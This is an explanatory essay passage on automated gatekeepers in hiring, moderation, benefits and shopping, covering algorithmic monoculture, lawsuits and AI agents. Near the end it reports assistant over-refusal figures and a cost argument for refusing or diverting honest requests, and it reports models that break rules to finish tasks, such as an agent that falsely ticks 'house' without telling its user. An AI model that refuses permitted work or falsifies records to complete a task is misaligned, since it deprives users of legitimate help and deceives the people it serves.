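Some people on social media use "algospeak", coded words meant to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 70 examples in interviews with content creators and linked them to TikTok's moderation. The examples are good evidence that creators use algospeak, but they don't show how many do or how often. Algospeak that gets past moderation may also confuse viewers.

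Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed something by showing it to few people. Suppression is hard to confirm, since a post may get few views because it is dull. About 3% of respondents had stopped using TikTok, and only one person gave excessive moderation as a reason. But because the survey covered only people who had posted, it missed anyone whom moderation had discouraged from ever posting.

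Job applicants adapt to software too. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes applicants who used word-cloud generators and ChatGPT to guess which keywords screening software scanned for, then added them to their CVs and cover letters. One worried that employers could lose the best people because those applicants "didn't use the right buzzwords".

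*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports a survey of 1,421 real applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Applicants who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adjustment.

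Applicants have some reason to worry about being screened out. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Workers*, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of employers used recruitment software to initially filter or rank candidates. For high-skilled jobs, 88% agreed that their process excluded qualified people who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skilled jobs. A common criterion was having no gap in full-time employment, which could exclude someone who had spent a year caring for a parent.

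These are shares of employers, so a firm that wrongly excluded one good applicant in a thousand counts the same as one that excluded half of them. The executives were also giving an opinion, and few could have known how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

A more recent survey suggests that software filters fewer CVs than applicants may fear. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) surveyed 1,725 respondents about applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to manage applications. Only 12% reported using it for all screening, 30% used it frequently, and 20% did not use it at all. The survey didn't cover whether the software excluded qualified people, so it can't be used to update the older figures.

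Applicants may still benefit from using AI to adapt their applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality. An applicant who writes her own letter could therefore lose to a weaker candidate who happened to use a model the evaluator favors.

### Answers simplified for a machine

People may also leave out something true because they think software can't deal with it, as the boat dweller does if she selects "house". *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) studied AI job interviews through interviews with people and Reddit comments, including 167 mostly about how to get through such interviews. Some applicants gave very structured, polished answers, and one explained that "the system couldn't handle nuance". Another avoided surprises because the system couldn't ask follow-up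 questions. Eighteen Reddit users and five interviewees reported exaggerating their energy or expressions, for example by forcing a smile.

This is useful evidence of people's reasons but weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, since people who had a bad experience are probably more likely to post about it. It also concerns interviews, and someone filling in a benefit form may behave differently because a false answer could count as fraud.

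Experiments provide better evidence that the assessor causes some of the change. Across 12 studies with 13,342 people, Goergen and colleagues found that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected AI to assess them. In one study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approached tasks. If an employer had required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

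### People who do not apply

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured lost applications directly in an experiment. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, then randomly assigned each of the 3,296 applicants a next step.

| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
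| Live online interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview with no interviewer | 2,535 | 40% |

Many strong applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview. Among people whose CVs scored in the top 10%, 92% confirmed their interest when they just had to click a link, but only 44% completed a recorded interview. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete one. This was unfortunate for them, because the AI tool that assessed the recordings scored women higher than human recruiters did.

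But applicants seem to have objected mainly to the recorded format. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that people would. The completion rate was three points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 606 people with suitable skills, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited more competitors and rated the process less fair.

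An applicant who drops out may find another job, so dropping out can hurt the employer without hurting the applicant. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied 34,493 applications for a junior software job. About 75% of the people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview did not complete it. Five months later, 16% of these dropouts reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and failed. The dropouts don't seem to have left mainly for better offers, and Aka and colleagues think they were less motivated to find a job. The employer may have benefited, since candidates shortlisted after an AI interview passed the final human interview more often, although the estimate was imprecise.

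*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) separated the effect of the assessor from that of effort by having all 1,191 British participants write a short application first. They then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a competition that paid £16 if their application ranked first of four. When GPT-4o judged the applications instead of a person, the share who entered fell from 33.1% to 30.0% among men and from 33.4% to 28.8% among women. Letting a person make the final decision after seeing GPT-4o's score recovered most of the loss among men and about half among women. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task received the best scores from GPT-4o but entered least often.

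Other applicants prefer to be interviewed by AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice of the two. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants with a choice picked AI. AI interviews also led to 12% more job offers, although human recruiters made every decision. In technology recruitment, *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports that using AI improved the supply of women applicants, the opposite of the British result.

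There is less evidence about public benefits. In one survey, some South Africans said they hadn't claimed the distress grant because they expected a refusal. Their situation is closer to the boat dweller's than a programmer's is, because a programmer can try other vacancies, while nobody else offers the grant. But the survey relied on people's own explanations and had no comparison group whose applications an official would decide.

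### What people say about automated decisions

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States how acceptable they found human and automated decisions. Each participant considered one of four scenarios, in which a company had to predict whether someone would develop heart disease, be a bad hire, reoffend or default on a mortgage. The table gives the share who found each kind of decision at least somewhat acceptable.

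| Decision | Made by a person | Made by software |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |

Participants significantly preferred human decisions in every scenario except insurance. Many thought a person could consider circumstances the data left out. One pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history. Another said that a borrower who looked risky because of past trouble might now be in a better position. The study's title comes from a participant in the prison scenario, who objected that a record of high risk can't capture such changes.

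Participants also worried that prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas could affect people's decisions, and some valued software because it was fast and had no emotions. When they had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment, 68% to 80% chose the more accurate system even if it favoured one group. One participant reasoned that it would at least give everyone else the correct result. By the same reasoning, a council could tolerate a system that gave wrong results only for boats.

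The concern about individual circumstances is older than current AI models. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were reluctant to use automated healthcare partly because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them, a concern the researchers called "uniqueness neglect". The concern was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when AI only supported a human decision.

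Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) later qualified this finding in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, explaining that people may still choose medical AI if its advantages outweigh their resistance to it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions.

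Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 participants and found only a small average aversion to AI, which often depended on how researchers had studied it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't require a personal approach. Novel cases do require a personal approach, so people with unusual circumstances may have good reason to be warier than average. But these attitudes don't show that anyone gave up an application or a post.

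### Whether the software is responsible

People sometimes adapt to things the software doesn't do. The applicants who forced a smile assumed that the system was tracking their faces, but the interview platform that Avery and colleagues used, which also served more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, assessed only a transcript. On TikTok, nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to believe that the algorithm censored posts about social justice, but they did not report significantly more removal or suppression of such posts.

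A false belief about an algorithm can still make someone say less, but correcting the belief may be enough. Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants presented themselves no more analytically than people who expected a human assessor. An institution could tell applicants what its software examines, although this would also help people who want to game the software.

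People also adapt to human assessors. In Goergen and colleagues' study, participants rated their analytical thinking 5.42 out of 7 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a human was and 5.85 when AI was. The increase with a human assessor was about two-fifths of the increase with AI. Officials can also demand much worse distortions, as the British pensions ministry did when it made transgender workers blame a clerk's mistake.

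Some adaptation is just compliance with a fair rule, as when moderation stops someone from posting threats. An applicant who describes a real skill in the employer's terms makes her CV easier to understand, but some applicants invent skills. Aka and colleagues found that about 21% of the applicants who completed an AI interview had listed a required skill in which they showed no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about skills, so the employer had good reason to test what people claimed.

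### How to measure what people stop doing

A study of lost activity has to begin before people decide whether to act. For the heating grant, an agency could write to a random sample of low-income households, telling half that software decides claims and the other half that an officer does. Both groups would use the same form, so any difference in applications would come from what people expected of the decision-maker. Researchers would then visit some of the households that hadn't applied and check whether they qualified. Without that check, the agency couldn't tell honest claimants who gave up from fraudsters whom the software had deterred.

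A third letter could say that software decides but that every kind of home counts, including boats. If boat dwellers applied as often after this letter as when an officer decided, the agency could fix the problem by explaining its rules better. The researchers should also compare the forms with what they find on their visits, to count applicants who described a boat as a house.

The study would need roughly 1,500 households for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in applications from 60% to 55%. If boat dwellers were 1% of households, a random sample would need about 150,000 households per letter to include that many of them. Finding them through marinas and mooring records would be much cheaper, but the agency would first have to suspect that its form was a problem for boat dwellers.

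## Shared models and AI agents: what happens as more institutions automate

If one employer wrongly rejects a programmer, the programmer can apply to another. That second chance is worth much less if the next employer screens applicants with the same software.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose that ten employers each have a 0.3 probability of wrongly refusing a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse her is:

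$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

If ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is about 6 in a million, and almost everyone gets several acceptances. If all ten use one model that always gives an applicant the same answer, three in ten applicants are rejected everywhere. The average applicant gets three refusals in either case, and an auditor who examined any single employer would find the same 30% error rate.

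Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar models by many institutions, so that they make the same mistakes. Even a little of it matters. Suppose that for one applicant in ten, all the employers rely on the same signal and give the same answer, and that they decide independently about everyone else:

$$0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3^{10} \approx 0.03$$

The chance of ten wrongful refusals is now 3%, about 5,000 times as high as with full independence.

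Institutions share systems partly because of cost. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that sharing components is enough to make their decisions more alike, even if they buy different products.

People with novel cases can be refused everywhere even if the institutions share nothing. If ten firms each build their own form and all overlook the same kind of career, each might refuse 90% of the people with that career. About 35% of those people (0.9¹⁰) would then be refused by all ten firms, and buying forms from ten different vendors would not help them.

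### Whether a shared model shuts more people out

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when the same algorithm or several algorithms based on the same data exclude a person in many places. In their view, a single arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem. A manager who interviewed only people with purple shoelaces would be foolish, but applicants could go elsewhere.

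A shared model can also be worse for employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, using either their own ranking or a more accurate common one. Under some conditions every firm prefers the common ranking, although they would hire better people on average if they all made their own. For example, suppose the common tool overlooks an excellent candidate 10% of the time, and two firms' own methods each overlook her 20% of the time. Each firm is less likely to miss her if it uses the tool. But if both use it, they both miss her 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they judge her independently.

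Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared model does not leave more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. When one firm hires the top person on the shared list, the runner-up is still available to the next firm. A shared model may change who misses out, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect it to shut out a whole race or gender more often than many separate models would.

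This argument is strong for jobs, because their number is roughly fixed. It is much weaker for a bank account, a social media post or a benefit that goes to everyone who qualifies. If five banks refuse the same customer, no other customer gets an account in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would be hired under varied algorithms if each firm took everyone above a fixed score. They set this case aside because it assumes more jobs, but many gatekeepers do accept everyone who meets a fixed standard.

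Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would stay jobless year after year, since any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. But a model can respond only to what it records, so this does little for an applicant whose relevant experience has no field in the data.

They find the lack of exploration more worrying. In their simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared all the results, an unlucky start could lead the whole population to abandon the better option. The population identified the better option more often when separate groups kept their own records. The lender that stopped lending to newsletter writers after ten unlucky loans had the same problem, and if every lender used its model, none would make the loans that could correct the mistake.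 But a model trained on ten lenders' records would start with 100 such loans instead of ten, so an unlucky start would be rarer.

A central model could explore deliberately, but its users may not want it to. A recruiter who pays for a list of the best candidates has little interest in interviewing an uncertain one so that other recruiters can learn from the result.

A shared model has advantages too. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that a single model that averaged many independent estimates did better than the separate models, though building one may be expensive. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate when one algorithm decides the outcomes. If every council bought its heating form from the same company, that company could leave "boat" off all the forms, but it could also add it to all of them at once.

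### How often models fail the same people

Researchers can test for monoculture by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems' mistakes were independent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to real job applications. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses commercial software for recognising speech, facial emotion and the mood of a text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates employers that rank CVs with language models.

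| Study | Failure by every system | Expected with independent decisions | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | No recommendation in ten applications | About 0.02% (rough) | 4% |
| Toups and colleagues | All three systems misread the emotion in a face (one dataset) | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | No interview from any of 20 simulated employers | 0.3% | About 20% |

The expected figure for the first study is a rough calculation that assumes every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average share. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found far more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.

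The data came from pymetrics, a company whose software scored 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. An applicant who would do the job well, but differently from current staff, could therefore score badly. The company also reused each person's results for 330 days, so one unusual performance could affect every application they made through pymetrics in that time.

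Employers rarely used the same model, although 42 models served more than one employer. Most of the similarity came from different models that weighed the same games in similar ways. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample against 495 models to find out whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. All 939 people with results got at least 52 recommendations. But most people in the data had applied for only one position, and an applicant would have to apply for about 25 related positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of getting no recommendations, compared with ten if the models were independent.

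The study measured repeated rejection but did not test whether the rejected people could do the jobs, so it does not show whether they were wrongly refused. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections across those firms closely matched what would be expected if each firm had decided independently. This suggests that a common vendor matters, though the comparison is imperfect because the invented applicants were all seeking entry-level jobs and some of the firms probably used screening software too.

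Better models may not help the people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, inputs that the other systems had also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but on average only 10% of the mistakes it did correct. In one year, Amazon's software corrected 303 of its mistakes on a set of Chinese reviews, but none were on reviews that both rival systems had also got wrong.

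People can also fail the same cases. In a set of skin disease images, Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists tended to be right or wrong on the same images as each other, even more than the models did. Replacing software with doctors would therefore not guarantee a useful second opinion. However, the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the doctors showed no such difference.

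Language models from different companies also share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one multiple-choice collection, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that progress alone will make models' mistakes more varied.

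In the hiring simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. Some of the people who got no interview may have been a poor fit. Kim and colleagues then limited each employer to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. Under these rules, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model, because a person whom one firm wanted usually had offers from all of them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when they ranked people at random. An applicant with little time to apply may therefore prefer a shared model if it ranks her well.

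### The cases against Workday and Eightfold

The best-known legal challenge to shared hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 job rejections. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed the claim that the software had a disparate impact, meaning that it harmed a protected group more than others, whatever its makers intended. She cited the number of rejections and the fact that some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

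In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she reasoned common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, which would also cover race, sex and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed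 feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would be more informative with rejection rates, since most applications for popular jobs fail anyway. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

The evidence may stay hidden even if the case continues. Law360 reports that a judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney–client privilege.

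A vendor's customer count is a poor measure of monoculture. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but that number overstates how far they share a model. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to decide whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

In January 2026, applicants filed a class action against another vendor, Eightfold AI, which scores candidates from 0 to 5. Eightfold calls the claims baseless. Erin Kistler, a product director with nearly 20 years' experience, says she has applied for thousands of jobs without getting an interview. Flanagan (2026), in *When You Can’t Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk*, calls it "algorithmic exclusion" when a vendor's low score follows a candidate to every employer using that vendor. Kistler's record alone can't establish why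 she was rejected, since her applications may have failed for different reasons at different firms.

Winning either lawsuit would not necessarily help someone with a novel case. American discrimination law protects groups defined by traits such as race, age and disability. A person whom every model scores low because of an unusual career may not belong to any of these groups.

### Twenty checks in a row

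Some requests have to pass many gatekeepers in sequence. A person renting a flat online might face an identity check, a credit check, an eviction search and a payment filter, each with several tests inside it. Suppose a legitimate task has to pass 20 automated checks, and each wrongly stops 1% of tasks. If the mistakes are independent, the share of tasks stopped is:

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

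Each check wrongly stops 1% of legitimate tasks, but together the checks stop 18%. To lower the total to 1%, each check would have to stop no more than about one legitimate task in 2,000. A team that runs only one check may see no reason to improve it, because eliminating its mistakes would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

Correlated mistakes change how many people are wrongly stopped and who they are. In the middle row of this table, 1% of people are atypical, each check wrongly stops half of them, and the average error rate is still 1% per check.

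| How the mistakes fall | All legitimate tasks stopped | Typical people stopped | Atypical people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Half of them on the atypical 1% | 10.5% | 9.6% | Nearly 100% |
| All of them on the same 1% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

With ten employers, correlation increased the number of people who got nothing, because one acceptance would have been enough. Here it reduces the number of tasks stopped, because a person who fails three checks loses only one task. In the first row, everyone fails occasionally and can usually succeed on another attempt, while in the last, one person in a hundred can never complete the task, however often they try. A manager who watched the total fall from 18.2% to 1% could miss this difference and would reasonably think the system had improved.

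An institution can reduce this harm by applying the result of a successful review to later checks. If an officer has confirmed that the boat dweller's address is a marina, the payment filter should not stop her for the same reason. This requires the checks to share corrections as well as scores.

### Agents that screen, apply, buy and appeal

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a person or an institution, add new gatekeepers to these sequences and also help people get through them. Public agencies have begun to use such tools, though much of the published information describes plans and rules, not results.

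In January 2026, the American government began a six-state trial called WISeR, which requires prior authorisation for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. Until then, traditional Medicare had required much less prior authorisation than private plans. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The companies can earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse doubtful requests. The clinician's review therefore needs to be more than a formality.

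Patients have AI tools as well. Counterforce Health, an American start-up, offers free software that drafts appeals against insurers' denials. Such tools could help many people, since patients appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials and most of those appeals succeed. But if the appeal rate doubled, insurers would have about 470,000 more appeals to decide each year. They might hire more reviewers, automate the reviews, or demand more documents. If they demanded more documents, patients without an AI tool would be worse off than before.

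In January 2026, the British government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the official website for public services, starting with help for job seekers. An assistant like this doesn't decide claims, but it can still act as a gatekeeper. If it wrongly tells the boat dweller that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and the agency will have no refusal to review.

Shopping is the clearest example of a customer's agent meeting an institution's gatekeeper. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy from participating Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Other agents use ordinary shop websites without an agreement. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a person using an ordinary browser, and said that outside agents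 should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to admit or refuse them. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the customer's permissions, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

Shops have good reasons to block bots. Criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers, and resellers use them to buy scarce goods before anyone else can. Even a real customer's agent could misread a web page and order the wrong thing. But a filter that sorts visitors into people and bots has no category for a bot sent by a customer. It could unintentionally lock out a blind shopper who relies on an agent to use a badly designed website.

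In October 2025, the payment company Visa announced a possible solution, a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents. This adds the missing category, but it also makes Visa's approval process a gatekeeper. A small developer whose agent serves an unusual group of customers may find it harder to get approval than a large company does.

### Assistants that refuse their own users

People increasingly use general AI assistants to write, study and program, so an assistant's refusal can stop legitimate work before any institution sees it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The model is old and the requests were chosen to be confusing, so this figure does not show how often current assistants refuse ordinary users.

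Later safeguards have been more precise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes separate models that Anthropic trained to check its assistant's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, these models reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the assistant's safety rules from 86% to 4.4%. In real use, they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is a good result for most users, but it means about 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and the average doesn't show whether these fall mainly on a few professions.

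Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, a milder form of refusal. A user whose request is diverted still gets an answer, but if the safeguard misjudged a harmless request, that answer may be worse than the one Fable 5 would have given.

The security case for such safeguards is strong. Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. A hospital technician who wants to test a repair and a criminal who wants to break in may ask the same question about a software flaw, and the assistant often cannot check which of them is asking.

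The rule for declining card payments explains why AI developers may turn away many honest users. If refusing an honest request costs £10 and helping an attacker costs £1 million, refusing costs less on average whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.001%. At that threshold, 99,999 of every 100,000 refused requests would be honest. Diverting a request to a weaker model harms an honest user less than refusing it, so the rule justifies diverting even more requests. A developer can reduce the number of honest requests it refuses or diverts by verifying professional users, but this excludes legitimate researchers who work alone or have no recognised employer.

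An assistant with hundreds of millions of users can also create a monoculture by itself. If it won't help with a certain kind of research, switching to a rival may solve the problem. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a rival could make the same mistake, but their tests covered answers to questions and rankings of CVs, so refusals would need a separate study.

### Forecasts about institutions run by AI

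The most pessimistic predictions go beyond individual refusals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and cooperation. If AI supplies more of what institutions need, they will have less reason to respond to the public. Changes in one area could also make problems in another harder to correct. For example, companies that have replaced their workers could use the profits to influence the government.

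This argument applies to gatekeepers. Officials who dislike a rule can ignore it, complain or resign, and an agency that replaces them with AI agents loses that resistance. If AI also answers the telephone, managers may hear less about the people the software refuses. But institutions also respond to people for reasons other than dependence on their labour. HM Revenue & Customs changed its child benefit checks within months of the complaints, and South Africa's High Court ruled against the government's automated grant checks. These examples don't refute a forecast about much more capable AI, but they show that complaints and courts can still force changes after an agency has automated.

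Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, mainly argue that a system of many interacting agents can cause harm even if each part does what its designers intended. They constructed two scenarios, one about electricity grids and one about social welfare, where the danger is "implicit social scoring". As an invented example, suppose the council's agent records that the boat dweller's claim needed three phone calls, and a housing association's agent treats this as a sign of a difficult tenant. She now has a rating that carries over from one organisation to another, although neither decided to rate residents. Such scenarios can help investigators know what to look for, but they are not evidence of how likely the harm is, and Darius and colleagues describe research on the subject as only beginning.

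There is also a good case that agents will make institutions more flexible. A language model could read an explanation from every claimant, which officers don't have time to do, and send unusual claims to an officer along with the relevant line of the policy. The boat dweller's agent could find the grant, explain her situation and draft an appeal. These abilities exist separately today. In the Philippines, applicants for customer service jobs received more offers after AI interviews than after human ones.

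No published trial has shown that agents on both sides reduce wrongful refusals in a benefits system. The experiments on exceptions give some reason to doubt it, since many models applied a stated policy more strictly than people did and some broke rules to finish their tasks. An agent told to get the heating grant might select "house" because that is the only answer that lets it submit the form. The council would then receive the same false record as before, and the boat dweller might not know her agent had sent it.
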